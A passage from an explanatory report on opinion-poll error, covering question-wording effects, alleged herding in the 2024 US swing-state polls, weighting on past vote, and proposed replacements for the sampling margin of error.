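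The largest gaps came on questions where people might want to make a good impression. On the telephone, 62 percent said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44 percent on the web. Hillary Clinton was rated "very unfavorable" by 19 percent on the telephone and 27 percent on the web. Among Republicans, the figures were 36 and 53 percent. Answers to questions about what people had done the day before, such as reading a newspaper, did not differ significantly.

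An average effect can be smaller than the effects within groups. By telephone, 54 percent of people said that black Americans face a lot of discrimination, compared with 44 percent on the web. White respondents were 13 points less likely to say so on the web, but black respondents were 15 points more likely. Both groups may have softened their answers for the interviewer, in opposite directions.

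That explanation implies that the web answers are closer to what people think, although Pew had no outside figure to check them against. One could also argue that what people will say to a stranger is worth measuring in its own right. Either way, a firm that polls by telephone and a firm that polls on the web will get different results on such questions, and the difference will look like a house effect.

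### The Holocaust question

In November 1992 the Roper Organization asked Americans, for the American Jewish Committee, whether it seemed "possible" or "impossible" that the Nazi extermination of the Jews "never happened". Of 992 adults, 22 percent answered "possible" and 12 percent didn't know. After the results came out the following April, news reports suggested that a third of Americans were open to Holocaust denial. The margin of error on the 22 percent was under 3 points, so sampling error could explain little of that result.

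To affirm that the Holocaust happened, a respondent to Roper's question had to say it was impossible that it never happened. Gallup tested whether this double negative had inflated the apparent doubt. In January 1994, according to an Associated Press report in the *Roanoke Times* (1994), it gave everyone a brief explanation of the Holocaust and then asked a random half of its sample Roper's question. It asked the other half, "Do you doubt that the Holocaust actually happened, or not?" In response to Roper's wording, 33 percent appeared to doubt the Holocaust, compared with 9 percent for the plain wording, according to *Pollster Disavows Results of Ajcommittee Holocaust Survey* (1994), from the Jewish news agency JTA. Nearly three quarters of the apparent doubt therefore came from the wording. When Gallup asked a more specific question, fewer than 3 percent said that the Holocaust definitely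 or probably did not happen. Gallup asked both halves this follow-up, according to *The Christian Science Monitor*'s *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll*.

Roper then repeated its own survey in March 1994, asking 991 people whether it seemed possible that the extermination never happened or whether they felt certain that it did. JTA's *New Ajcommittee Poll Shows 1.1 Percent Deny Holocaust; Refutes Earlier Survey* (1994) reports that 1.1 percent said it was possible, 8 percent were unsure and 91 percent were certain. This comparison is weaker than Gallup's because sixteen months had passed, two Holocaust museums had opened and *Schindler's List* had come out. If people's true views in 1992 matched the 1994 answers, about a quarter of those who gave a definite answer in the first survey had said the opposite of what they meant.

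The same wording caused different amounts of confusion in different surveys. Roper's question gave 22 percent in one American survey and 33 percent in another. David Harris of the American Jewish Committee said that it gave only 5 to 8 percent in Britain, France and Germany, which for a while made the wording look sound. Roper missed the problem before publication because the answers fitted the rest of the survey, in which many people had shown little knowledge of the Holocaust.

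Unlike the welfare wordings, the two Roper wordings were meant to measure the same thing, but one of them failed to do so. Burns Roper, the firm's chairman, said the firm should never have approved that question. Even the clear questions did not agree exactly. Gallup found that 9 percent doubted the Holocaust happened and fewer than 3 percent denied it, while in Roper's second survey almost everyone who wasn't certain was unsure rather than denying it. Doubt, denial and uncertainty are different quantities, and a headline about "Holocaust deniers" would be accurate only for the people who denied it.

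### Questions about the vote

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues call election polls "arguably less susceptible" to errors of this kind. Rothschild and Goel, two of the researchers on that study, wrote in *The New York Times* ("When You Hear the Margin of Error Is Plus or Minus 3," 2016) that they believed wording and interviewers mattered less than other sources of error in American election polls. Neither piece measures the effect, but it is probably small, because most firms ask in nearly the same words and respondents have to make the same choice in November. In the 2004 experiment by Walsh and colleagues, a quite different question moved John Kerry's share by about a point, which also suggests a small effect.

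Whether a poll names minor candidates can change how much support it finds for them. Political Wire's *Why It's So Hard to Poll RFK Jr.'s Support* (2024) quotes *The New York Times* as saying that naming such candidates may exaggerate their support, but a poll that omits them can't capture it. In the 2009 race for governor of New Jersey, October polls put an independent, Chris Daggett, at 14 and even 20 percent. Woolley and Cassino (2010), in *Polling a Third Party Challenger*, first asked 667 likely voters about the two main candidates only, and 4 percent volunteered Daggett's name. They then asked again with a third choice. Half the sample heard "Chris Daggett, the independent", and 17 percent picked him. The other half heard "Gary Steele, the independent", an obscure tax lawyer who was also on the ballot, and 12 percent picked him, though nobody had volunteered his name when first asked.

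The gap between Daggett's 17 percent and Steele's 12 percent could have been due to chance. Most of Daggett's apparent support thus came from voters who wanted somebody other than the main candidates. He won 5.8 percent of the vote. Commentators said that his supporters had deserted him when they saw he couldn't win, but Woolley and Cassino think he never had most of those supporters. Some journalists had reported Steele's 12 percent as a sign that a new contender had arrived. One university's poll, which offered "or someone else" after Daggett's name, had consistently found less support for him than polls without that phrase.

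Order matters as well. In May 2024, as Ipsos's *New York Times – Ipsos Election Poll Wording Experiment* (2024) describes, the firm randomly divided 1,021 adults, including 814 registered voters. One half first chose between Joe Biden, Donald Trump and an unnamed "other", and then saw a full list of candidates. The other half saw the full list first. The list included William Davis, "the third-party candidate", who was really an editor at the *Times*. The published results for the half that started with the short question (Ipsos, 2024) and the comparison of both halves in *Who's Gonna Win This Thing?, Part II*, on the website Electoral-vote.com, give three figures for Robert F. Kennedy Jr.:

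| How voters could choose Kennedy | Support |
|---|---|
| By writing his name under "other" | 2% |
| From the full list, when it came first | 7% |
| From the full list, after the short question | 13% |

The difference between 7 and 13 percent is larger than the 4.5 points or so that chance could explain. People who had already chosen between Biden and Trump may have felt free to register a protest the second time. Davis got 1 percent in either order.

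These effects change Kennedy's poll numbers far more than the gap between Biden and Trump. In May 2024 Quinnipiac University (2024) had Biden ahead by 48 to 47 in a two-way question and by 41 to 38 when it named three other candidates. In June it had Trump ahead by 49 to 45 and then by 43 to 37. Each man lost between 6 and 9 points when the list grew, but the lead moved by only 2, towards Biden in May and towards Trump in June. As a share of the two-party vote, that is a change of about 1.5 points, some of which could be rounding. The *Hawaii Tribune-Herald*'s *RFK Jr. is 2024's X factor, new polls show* reports that including Kennedy also left the Biden–Trump result virtually unchanged in six battleground states, although he drew roughly 10 percent.

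The strongest evidence against Rothschild and Goel comes from a one-word change to the Reuters/Ipsos poll. In the summer of 2016, that poll had Hillary Clinton ahead of Trump by 10 points on average, while other polls had her ahead by 5. *The Rationale Behind the Redesign of the Reuters/Ipsos Presidential Ballot Question* describes Ipsos's search for the cause. Its online poll offered a "Neither/Other" choice, left over from telephone polling, when interviewers accepted such answers but never read them out. Other online firms offered "Other" or no such choice.

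Ipsos assigned about 940 people to each of three ballots: its own, the same ballot without the word "Neither", and one with no such option. "Neither/Other" attracted about 5 points more than "Other", and Clinton's lead was consistently larger on the ballot with "Neither". Ipsos concluded that lukewarm Trump supporters were using the option to avoid choosing a candidate. But data from around the party conventions suggested that lukewarm Clinton supporters were doing so, so the direction of the effect probably depended on which campaign was struggling at the time. Ipsos dropped "Neither" in late July, partly to match other pollsters' questions. If the word explained the whole difference from other polls, it changed the lead by 5 points, or each candidate's share by 2.5.

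### How much wording adds to the scatter

If half of all firms use one wording, half use another, and the answers differ by g points, then every firm is g/2 points from the midpoint. The choice of wording therefore adds a component with standard deviation g/2 to the deviations dᵢ.

| Choice of wording | Gap, in points | Standard deviation it adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Welfare" or "assistance to the poor" | 43.7 | 21.9 |
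| The median spending item | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Naming minor candidates or not (Biden's two-party share) | about 1.5 | about 0.75 |

On issues, even an ordinary rewording can make polls of 800 people vary by more than the 1.77 points that come from sampling, and an unlucky rewording makes the margin of error irrelevant. In a race between two main candidates, wording would account for about a quarter of the variance produced by the 1.5-point deviations assumed earlier. That is roughly what Rothschild and Goel's judgement implies, as long as polls of the same race are compared on the two-party share. Comparing Biden's raw 48 percent with his 41 would suggest a disagreement that isn't there.

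Standard wording reduces scatter but can leave a shared error. If every firm had read out Daggett's name in 2009, the polls might have agreed that he was in the high teens, and the vote would have shown that they were all wrong. Polls on issues are never checked against a vote. Survey researchers re-examined the Roper question because 22 percent was so hard to believe. If the double negative had only raised the figure from 9 percent to 14, probably nobody would have looked into it.

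## When polls agree more than chance allows

In the seven swing states of the 2024 presidential election, polls lay closer together than simple random samples of the same size would, and some analysts accused pollsters of copying one another. Most of the errors described so far cannot explain this, because they either shift all the polls of a race together or push them apart.

### Counting the near-ties

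On 1 November 2024, four days before the vote, the forecaster Nate Silver argued in his newsletter that pollsters were making their results look alike. Hot Air (2024), a conservative website, quotes his calculation. For each swing-state poll, Silver calculated the chance that a simple random sample of that size would show a lead of 2.5 points or less if the race was exactly tied. The chance was about 40 percent for the smallest polls, of 400 people, and almost 95 percent for the largest, of 5,686. Across all the polls it was 55 percent.

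Almost 80 percent of the polls with at least some October interviews, 193 of 249, showed a lead of 2.5 points or less, according to a passage of Silver's post quoted in emptywheel's *Male Pollsters Shocked — Shocked!! — When a Woman Pollster Discovers Women Voters*. Silver put the odds of so many near-ties at 1 in 9.5 trillion. The clustering was tightest in Wisconsin, where 33 of 36 polls were that close, and in Pennsylvania, where, according to The Daily Wire, 42 of 47 were.

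In *A lot of state poll results show ties* (NBC10 Boston, 2024), Josh Clinton and John Lapinski compare 321 swing-state polls with the results random samples would produce in a tied race. They use samples of 863 people, the polls' average sample size.

| Lead, to the nearest point | Expected share of polls | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | 11% | 21% (69 polls) |
| 1 point either way | 21% | 17% (55 polls) |
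| More than 5 points | 10% | 3% (9 polls) |

Altogether, 124 polls (39 percent) were within one point, compared with the 32 percent expected by chance. Clinton and Lapinski say this figure and the number of exact ties are both roughly double what chance predicts, but that is true only of the ties.

The middle row of the table is odd because exact ties outnumbered one-point leads. In Pennsylvania, 20 of 59 polls showed an exact tie and only 6 showed a one-point lead. If polls follow a bell curve centred on a tie, one-point leads should outnumber exact ties, unless the curve is so narrow that hardly any poll shows a lead of 2 points or more. Rounding may account for part of this, since a poll whose two published shares add up to an even number, such as 100, can't show a one-point lead. Some pollsters may also have preferred to publish a tie.

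### What the odds assume

Both calculations assume that all seven states were tied, which favors the pollsters. If one candidate had been ahead in a state, even fewer polls there should have shown a margin near zero.

Silver's odds of 1 in 9.5 trillion also assume that the polls are independent, as he points out. But many firms polled several states, or the same state repeatedly, with the same methods each time. If the 249 polls carried only as much independent information as 50, the chance of 78 percent of them being so close would be about 1 in 1,600, which is still too small to put down to luck.

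The 55 percent figure depends mainly on the assumption that poll results vary as much as simple random samples would. Under that assumption, the lead in a tied race has a standard deviation of 3.3 points for polls of 900 interviews. If some feature of the polls reduced that to 2 points, about 79 percent of them would fall within 2.5 points of a tie, and Silver's count would not be surprising.

### Scatter in three elections

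An AAPOR task force measured the scatter without assuming that any state was tied. It took the battleground states with at least five presidential polls in the last two weeks, subtracted each state's polling average from its polls, and calculated the standard deviation of the differences.

| Year | Average standard deviation of the lead, in points | Size of random sample that would scatter as much |
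|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.5 | about 820 |
| 2020 | 3.3 | about 920 |
| 2024 | 2.3 | about 1,890 |

The last column is calculated from the formula for a close race, in which the standard deviation of the lead is 100/√n points. Typical state polls have 800 or 900 respondents, so the polls of 2016 and 2020 scattered about as much as random samples would. That is less scatter than one would expect. If weighting had made standard errors 30 percent larger, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found for some national polls, the standard deviation would have been about 4.3 points even with no differences between firms.

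In 2024 the variance was about half of what random sampling predicts. One state's polls would have been too few to establish this. Ten polls with a standard deviation of 2.3 points give a Cochran's Q of about 4.3. The average under random sampling is 9, but a value as low as 4.3 occurs by chance about one time in nine. AAPOR, however, had 190 results from the seven swing states, and that many random samples of 900 would almost never agree so closely.

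### Herding

Silver's explanation was herding, in which pollsters use other polls, or their own expectations, to decide what to publish. A firm can herd by choosing whichever reasonable set of weights brings its result closer to the average, by adding interviews when the early ones look strange, or by declining to publish an outlier. None of this requires inventing data, and a pollster who doubts a surprising result may herd without thinking of it as cheating.

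Clinton and Lapinski describe pollsters' incentive to avoid outliers. People grade pollsters on accuracy, and a firm that conducts only a few polls can't count on its bad luck averaging out, so an outlier could damage its reputation. Silver thought the incentive was doubled in 2024 because the polling averages showed a nearly tied race. A firm that published a tie would agree with its competitors and could not be accused of picking the wrong winner. The blogger emptywheel replied that Silver had trained pollsters to do this by grading them for 16 years.

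Silver was most suspicious of the British firm Redfield & Wilton, which polled all seven states and had both candidates at 47 or 48 percent in every one. By Clinton and Lapinski's figure, a random sample from a tied state has a 32 percent chance of showing a lead of a point or less, so the chance that all seven would do so is about 1 in 2,900. But Silver picked out this firm after seeing its results, and dozens of others were polling.

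### Comparing each poll with earlier and later ones

To test for herding, AAPOR measured how far each poll was from the average of other firms' polls in the seven days before its release, and from their average in the seven days after. A pollster can copy only polls that already exist, so a herding firm's polls should be closer to the earlier average than to the later one.

The two distances were statistically indistinguishable in 2024, even after allowing for firms' house effects. Only one firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier ones, and testing many firms could easily produce one such result by chance. AAPOR concluded that firms had not nudged their numbers towards the consensus.

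The test can easily miss herding, though. Suppose one firm moves every result halfway towards the average of the previous ten polls, while the other firms report what they find and their results scatter by 3.3 points. If opinion is stable, the herding firm's polls will typically be 1.7 points from the earlier average and 2.0 points from the later one. That 0.3-point difference is too small to detect with a dozen polls. If every firm did the same, the difference would be even smaller, because the later polls would be pulled towards nearly the same average.

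The test also cannot detect firms steering towards something other than recent polls. A firm that adjusted its results towards a tie or the 2020 result, or withheld its outliers, would be about equally close to the earlier and later averages as long as neither average moved much. The test is therefore decent evidence that firms were not chasing a moving average, but weak evidence against the kind of herding that Silver described.

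### How weighting on past vote reduces scatter

Clinton and Lapinski thought a different cause was more likely, which was that pollsters had started weighting on how people voted in the previous election. Good Authority found that about three quarters of national polls in 2024 weighted on past vote or party, up from a quarter in 2016. Such weighting can bring poll results closer together even if no pollster looks at anyone else's work.

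A reader of Wang (2024) explained why in *Herding, or judgment?*, using a bag of nine coins. Four have two heads, four have two tails, and one is an unfair coin with a head and a tail. You repeatedly draw a coin, look at it, flip it and put it back, to estimate how often flips from this bag come up heads. You could count heads, but the count depends heavily on how many two-headed coins you happened to draw. If you know what is in the bag, you can ignore that luck, because only flips of the unfair coin tell you anything new.

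Voters who chose a party last time are much like the two-headed and two-tailed coins. Divide the electorate into groups by past vote, and let group g have a share W_g of the electorate and support candidate A at the rate p_g. The variance of a single respondent's answer then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ W_g p_g(1 − p_g) + Σ W_g(p_g − p)²

The first sum is disagreement within groups, and the second is the difference between groups. In a simple random sample both contribute to the error, because the sample can contain too many of A's past voters by chance. Weighting each group to its known share removes that kind of luck, and with it the second sum. The variance of A's share in the poll falls to roughly

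(1/n) × Σ W_g p_g(1 − p_g)

The reduction in random variation is large when past vote predicts present vote well. CHIP50, an academic project that surveys all 50 states, found in 2024 that about 5 percent of Joe Biden's 2020 voters had switched to Donald Trump and about 5 percent of Trump's had switched to Kamala Harris. Another 5 or 6 percent were wavering, and about 15 percent of the sample were new voters, who split almost evenly. The table applies these figures to polls of 900 people in a tied race, leaving out the waverers, who make little difference.

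| Electorate and weighting | Variance of one answer that remains | Standard deviation of the lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with no weighting on past vote | 0.25 | 3.3 |
| Everyone voted last time and 5% switch, weighted on past vote | 0.048 | 1.5 |
| The same, but 15% are new voters who split evenly | 0.078 | 1.9 |

Sam Wang, who runs the forecasting site Princeton Election Consortium, showed the same effect by simulation. In his electorate, 45 percent lean Democratic and vote for the Democrat nine times in ten, 45 percent lean Republican and vote for the Democrat one time in ten, and the remaining 10 percent split evenly. He drew 10,000 samples, and weighting them to the true size of each group visibly narrowed the spread of results. By the formula above, the spread should shrink by about a third. Wang concluded that people can mistake ordinary weighting for herding.

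Kish's design effect can't show this gain, because it is always at least 1. In *A Tale of Two Design Effects*, Timm (2024) recommends an alternative by Henry and Valliant that falls below 1 when weighting makes a poll more precise. In the last row of the table, the true design effect is about 0.31, which would make 900 interviews as precise as a random sample of about 2,900. Timm thinks the industry's habit of describing weighting with Kish's design effect helps explain why so many people took the polls' close agreement as proof of herding.

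### Whether weighting explains all of it

If three quarters of the swing-state polls had a standard deviation of 1.9 points and the rest had one of 3.3, the overall standard deviation would be 2.3, which is AAPOR's figure for 2024. The match is partly luck, because the three-quarters share comes from national polls and the calculation assumes no differences between firms.

The 2016 polls give a rough idea of how large those differences are. Only a quarter of them weighted on past vote or party, and the same calculation predicts a standard deviation of 3.0 for that year, but AAPOR measured 3.5. The remaining variance corresponds to deviations of about 1.8 points on the lead. Adding deviations of that size raises the 2024 prediction from 2.3 to 2.9, so weighting on past vote can account for about half of the fall from 3.5 to 2.3. The rest came either from firms' other methods also becoming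 more alike or from herding by some firms. Wider use of voter files to choose whom to call and more elaborate likely-voter models, both of which AAPOR mentions, would also have drawn polls together.

Weighting also makes Redfield & Wilton's seven near-ties less suspicious. If the firm weighted on past vote and its samples were average in size, the chance that all seven leads would be a point or less rises from 1 in 2,900 to about 1 in 50.

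Real surveys show the effect too. CHIP50 compared its 2024 estimates for each state with the averages of the polling site FiveThirtyEight. With demographic weights alone, eight states were more than 5 points from the average. When CHIP50 also weighted on past vote, no state was that far from it, and the typical gap fell to 1.4 points. Some of this agreement arose because both sets of figures were now tied to the same 2020 results.

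### AAPOR's re-weighting experiment

AAPOR also had the raw interviews from several dozen 2024 polls. If firms had chosen weights to match the consensus, weighting all the interviews by the same method should produce results that are further apart than the published ones. The task force weighted all the samples to common demographic targets, and then to the 2020 vote as well. The figures below cover the roughly 48 samples that recorded respondents' 2020 vote, although the set behind the last row may differ slightly.

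| Weights | Average error towards the Democrats, in points | Standard deviation of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| Each firm's own | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Common demographic targets | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Common demographic targets and 2020 vote | 3.4 | 4.1 |

The fixed recipe produced results at least as close together as the firms' own weights did, so there is no sign that firms tuned their weights to agree. Adding the 2020 vote to the demographic targets cut the variance by nearly 40 percent, less than the 69 percent in the worked example. The samples come from different contests and use different methods, and weighting on past vote doesn't remove the scatter this causes.

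This is better evidence against herding than the before-and-after test, since it doesn't depend on the polling average moving. Its weakness is that firms volunteered their data, and a firm that had been adjusting its results would have had good reason to withhold its interviews. The collection also could not include polls that firms never published.

Before Britain's 2015 general election, the polls agreed that the Conservatives and Labour were tied, but the Conservatives won by 6.6 points. The *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* found that the variance of the Conservative lead across polls fell in the final week, in a way consistent with herding. The estimated variance halved between the early campaign and the day before the vote, though with so few polls the trend was not statistically significant.

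Five of the firms had changed their methods during the campaign, but undoing those changes restored less than a tenth of the lost variance. When the inquiry weighted every firm's final interviews in the same way, including by past vote, the results spread out, from a 4-point Labour lead to a 2-point Conservative one. This would be expected whether firms had chosen their weights with the result in mind or had each developed weights that suited their own kind of sample, so the inquiry said only that herding may have contributed.

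### Agreement and accuracy

Herding can make a single poll more accurate. In 2024, Ann Selzer published a final Iowa Poll that had Harris ahead by 47% to 44%, far from what others expected, and Trump won the state by 13 points. A pollster who had shelved that result or moved it towards the consensus would have avoided such a large miss. But herding makes the average of the polls less reliable, because a poll that repeats earlier polls adds little new information and can't correct their errors.

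Weighting on past vote causes a similar problem even when every pollster works independently. In the worked example, A leads by 90 points among A's past voters and trails by 90 among B's. If the weighting target has one point too many of A's past voters and one point too few of B's, every poll that uses it overstates A's lead by 1.8 points. The polls are then closer to one another, but their average is further from the truth. CHIP50 warned before the election that an average of such polls is largely an average of their modelling assumptions, and that averaging helps less when pollsters share those assumptions.

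In 2024 the polls agreed closely but shared an error, which averaged 2.7 points towards the Democrats across all offices, according to AAPOR. With about 27 late polls per swing state and a scatter of 2.3 points, the margin of error on each state's average lead would have been about 0.9 points if the polls had been independent and unbiased. The polls actually missed by about 2 points in the average swing state, according to Silver Bulletin's *Polling is becoming more of an art than a science*.

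Polls that agree closely can still be accurate. The American polls of 2024 agreed more closely than those of 2016 and 2020 and were also more accurate, and in AAPOR's experiment the weights that reduced the scatter also reduced the lean. Past vote is a good predictor. CHIP50 calculated that each state's 2016 result differed from its 2020 result by about 2 points on average, while FiveThirtyEight's polling averages for 2020 were off by about 3. But the British polls of 2015 agreed closely and were badly wrong, and their scatter would not have distinguished them from the American polls of 2024.

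For 900 interviews, the sampling formula gives a margin of error of 6.5 points on the lead. This is too wide for polls weighted on past vote, whose leads in the worked example vary by only 3.6 points either way. But if the polls share an error of 2.7 points, the 6.5-point margin would contain the result about 98 percent of the time, compared with only about 70 percent for a margin corrected to 3.6 points.

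## Ways of stating the error that the margin leaves out

Pollsters and statisticians have proposed several replacements for the sampling margin. This section compares them using one poll of 800 respondents, which puts candidate A at 50 percent with a stated margin of 3.5 points. Only 1 percent of the people the firm called responded.

### Doubling the margin

The quickest correction is to double the stated margin, which gives 6.9 points for this poll. Josh Clinton told Undark that he advises his students to at least double every margin of error they see. In the same article, Brian Schaffner, a political scientist at Tufts University, suggested that the industry could report doubled margins, though he called the rule a shorthand. The rule is based on the finding by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues that total error in state polls was about twice what most margins implied.

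In January 2026 a reader of *Survey Statistics* called the rule "a bit nonsensical", because a poll's bias doesn't usually depend on its sample size. Gelman, one of the researchers on the 2018 study, agreed. He said the factor of two was a convenient summary of the study's results but problematic as a general rule.

Doubling a margin of error quadruples the variance behind it, so the doubling rule is right only when non-sampling error has three times the variance of sampling error. In the 2018 study, Senate polls typically missed by 3.7 points, compared with the 2.0 expected from sampling alone. That leaves a non-sampling variance of about 9.7, which is three times the sampling variance of a poll of about 770 people. Presidential polls were more accurate, so the rule would be right for them at about 3,300 people.

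A better use of the same record keeps the two kinds of error apart. If v is the variance that past polls had beyond sampling, then

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + v)

| Respondents | Stated margin | Doubled margin | Margin with past Senate error | Margin with past presidential error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| 800 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| 8,000 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

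Doubling the margin of error is most misleading for large polls. YouGov's final poll before Britain's 2024 general election had 47,751 respondents, so its doubled margin would have been 0.9 points, but it overstated Labour's share by 4.3 points.

The factor also varies with the polls studied. Undark cites Irving Crespi's 1988 review of 430 polls from the 1980s, whose errors were three to four times what chance would produce. A later post in *Survey Statistics* mentions a milder heuristic from Meng, "double your variance", which would widen the margin only to 4.9 points. According to the same post, the true factor can be huge for nonrandom samples.

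The reader also argued that small, carefully designed random samples tend to have less total error than very large samples of volunteers. The 2024 evidence is mixed. Morris cites an analysis by Peter Enns of Verasight and three colleagues, in which random-sample polls missed the presidential margin by 3.3 points on average and other polls by 4.1. But non-random polls from firms that disclose their methods missed by 2.3. Verasight is a polling firm that defends non-random samples, so it has a stake in that result.

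### The British statement

British pollsters already publish a margin based on past polls. The British Polling Council, an association of polling firms, requires its members to state that a party's true support has a 9 in 10 chance of being within 4 points of the poll's figure, and a 2 in 3 chance of being within 2. The Council took these numbers from the final polls of every general election since 2001. The imaginary poll would therefore have a margin of 4 points at 90 percent confidence, and so would a poll of 8,000 people.

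The rule did badly for the largest parties in 2024. The British Polling Council's *The Performance of the Polls in the 2024 General Election* lists 19 final polls, all of which overstated Labour, 11 of them by more than 4 points. Across the five parties it names, 82 percent of the estimates were within 4 points of the result and 55 percent were within 2. Much of that accuracy comes from the small parties, because a poll is unlikely to miss a party with 7 percent of the vote by more than 4 points.

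### Why the record cannot give the next error

Past elections show how large the shared error b usually is, but nobody can tell before a vote what it will be in that race. With the errors assumed earlier, the correct 95 percent margin for a poll of 800 is 6 points. The result falls within that margin about 99 percent of the time in races where b is zero, and 81 percent of the time where b is 4 points.

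Analysts also don't know exactly how errors vary. The British figures come from only a handful of elections, so they provide few observations of b. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* says that the credibility of historical evidence depends on how stable one thinks the election environment is.

A more ambitious approach is to use past errors to adjust the estimate itself. Chooi took the average correlation between supporting Trump and answering the Cooperative Election Study in 2016, put it into Meng's identity and subtracted the implied error from the 2024 figures. The typical error in Trump's share across the states fell from 13 points to 5. Chooi attributes the improvement to the correlations being similar in the two years and warns that the next election's may be different.

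The correction can't be applied to the poll of 800, because the correlation depends on what fraction of voters a survey reaches. With about 140 million voters, the 2016 correlation of −0.0045 would imply that the poll had understated Trump's share by 94 points. An analyst would have to carry forward the error in points instead. National polls overstated Harris's margin by 2.5 points in 2024, but subtracting that from the Democrats' final lead of about 9 points in 2026 generic-ballot polls would have increased the error from about 5 points to nearly 8.

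### Bounds on what nonrespondents think

Dominitz and Manski start from what the interviews cannot show. Let r be the response rate, m the share of respondents who support A, and q the share of everyone else who does. Then A's true share is

p = r × m + (1 − r) × q

If the people called are a random sample, the poll provides estimates of r and m but no information about q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. So p must lie between r × m, if no nonrespondents support A, and r × m + (1 − r), if they all do. This interval is 1 − r wide, so more interviews at the same response rate would not narrow it. In the imaginary poll, A's support could be anywhere from 0.5 to 99.5 percent with a response rate of 1 percent, and from 1 to 99 percent with a response rate of 2 percent.

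If the pollster must give one figure, the middle of the interval is the safest, because it can be wrong by at most half the width. Dominitz and Manski define the total margin of error as the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, which adds the largest sampling variance to the largest squared bias:

total margin of error = ½ × √(r²/n + (1 − r)²)

For the imaginary poll this is 49.5 points. Sampling contributes almost nothing to it.

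The margin shrinks only if the pollster assumes something about nonrespondents. One option is to limit q to a range, which multiplies the second term by the square of the range's width. Another is to limit the gap between q and m. If that gap lies between δ₀ and δ₁, the best estimate is m + (1 − r)(δ₀ + δ₁)/2, and

total margin of error = ½ × √(1/n + (1 − r)²(δ₁ − δ₀)²)

| Assumption about nonrespondents | Estimate for A | Total margin of error, in points |
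|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 49.5 |
| Between 30 and 70 percent support A | 50 | 19.8 |
| Support for A is 0 to 10 points lower than among respondents | 45 | 5.3 |
| Support for A is within 5 points of respondents', either way | 50 | 5.3 |
| Support for A is the same as among respondents | 50 | 1.8 |

The last row is based on the assumption behind the conventional margin. It gives 1.8 points instead of 3.5 because Dominitz and Manski do not multiply by 1.96, though they say one could.

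They applied the third assumption to the *Times* and Siena poll of summer 2024, reasoning that supporters of the trailing candidate, Joe Biden, were less willing to respond. Trump's share of the two-party vote fell from 54.4 percent to 49.5, plus or minus 5.1, which erased his lead. Biden left the race weeks later, so no election tested the adjustment. They based the range of 30 to 70 percent on a Pew finding that about two thirds of registered voters are partisans, split almost evenly. That finding came from a survey with a cumulative response rate of 4 percent, so it also depends on an assumption about nonrespondents.

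Nonrespondents are 99 percent of the population here, so the gap between q and m is almost exactly the poll's error. Assuming that the gap is at most 10 points therefore amounts to assuming that the poll is wrong by at most 10 points. A critic can fairly say that the method only restates the pollster's assumption. The conventional margin has the same weakness, because it depends on the unstated assumption that the gap is zero, at least within each weighting group.

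Dominitz and Manski suggest extending the method to turnout by setting bounds on how many respondents will not vote and how many of those classed as unlikely voters will vote. That version might have helped the 2026 polls more than the one for nonresponse.

### Publishing a range of weightings

Morris recommends that pollsters publish the results of several defensible weightings. For his own polls from May to July 2026, he would have shown a Democratic lead of 7.1 to 9.2 points instead of 7.1 alone. For the imaginary poll that had A ahead by 1.8 points with one party target and behind by 1.8 with another, the pollster would report A's share as 49.1 to 50.9 percent. Applying the stated margin of sampling error at both ends widens that range to 45.6 to 54.4 percent.

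He also advises testing variables that have no official target. Nobody has a count of liberal voters, for example, but a pollster can weight to several plausible figures and see whether the lead changes. In the Wisconsin primary poll, adding ideology and income moved Hong's lead by 11 points. A pollster who had run the test before the vote could have warned readers.

The range is useful only if one of the weightings on the list is about right, and the pollster chooses the list. A firm that wants to look precise can leave out weightings that would widen the range. Even with a long list, the range may not include the true result. Josh Clinton weighted one 2024 poll in twelve ways, and all twelve overstated how well Harris would do.

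### Letting the vote itself affect who answers

Another method simulates nonresponse that weighting cannot fix, in which people's votes affect whether they answer, even among people with the same traits. Rebecca Andridge, Brady West and colleagues call this method the measure of unadjusted bias for proportions. Andridge explains the steps in *Applying Non-ignorable Missing Data Methods to U.S. Election Polling Data* (2022).

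The analyst first uses the respondents' age, education, party and other traits to build a score that predicts support for A. The analyst then compares the average score of respondents with that of nonrespondents, which requires outside data on the electorate's traits. Suppose the nonrespondents' average is 0.1 standard deviations lower, so people with traits typical of A's supporters were more likely to answer.

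The last step converts the gap in scores into a gap in votes. The model treats each vote as the visible result of an unseen preference on a continuous scale, and c is the correlation between that preference and the score. The analyst then picks a number φ between 0 and 1. At 0, response depends on the score but not on the vote itself. At 1, it depends on the vote, and the score matters only as a clue to the vote. The gap in preference is the gap in scores multiplied by

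(φ + (1 − φ)c)/(φc + (1 − φ))

This factor is c when φ is 0, 1 when φ is 0.5, and 1/c when φ is 1. If scores are equally spread out in both groups, the imaginary poll's 50 percent becomes:

| Correlation between score and preference | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 46.8% | 46.1% | 45.1% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 46.1% | 31.0% |

Andridge reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.86 for American polls that recorded party and ideology, which make the range narrow. With weak predictors, the range becomes very wide and approaches the assumption-free bounds, which she calls useless at polls' response rates. Because φ cannot be estimated from the data, she and West treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely and report the resulting interval.

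West (2022), in *Evaluating Pre-Election Polling Estimates Using a New Measure of Non-Ignorable Selection Bias*, tests the measure on 18 polls whose elections had known results. Nine were telephone polls of American states in 2020, with response rates of 4.5 to 9.1 percent, and nine were polls of Britain's 2015 general election. On bias alone, the measure gave the best adjustment for 11 polls and ordinary weighting did for 7. On bias and variance together, the measure did best for 10 polls, weighting for 4 and the unadjusted figures for 4. The comparison slightly favoured the measure, because West included two versions of it, one with demographics only and one with all the variables.

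The measure detected a bias against Trump in Minnesota and Wisconsin and moved the Wisconsin estimate in the right direction, but it missed the bias in Pennsylvania. In Britain no method was consistently best. Andridge's American analysis took the electorate's traits from a large survey of voters that was not available before the election, so it could not have been used as a forecast.

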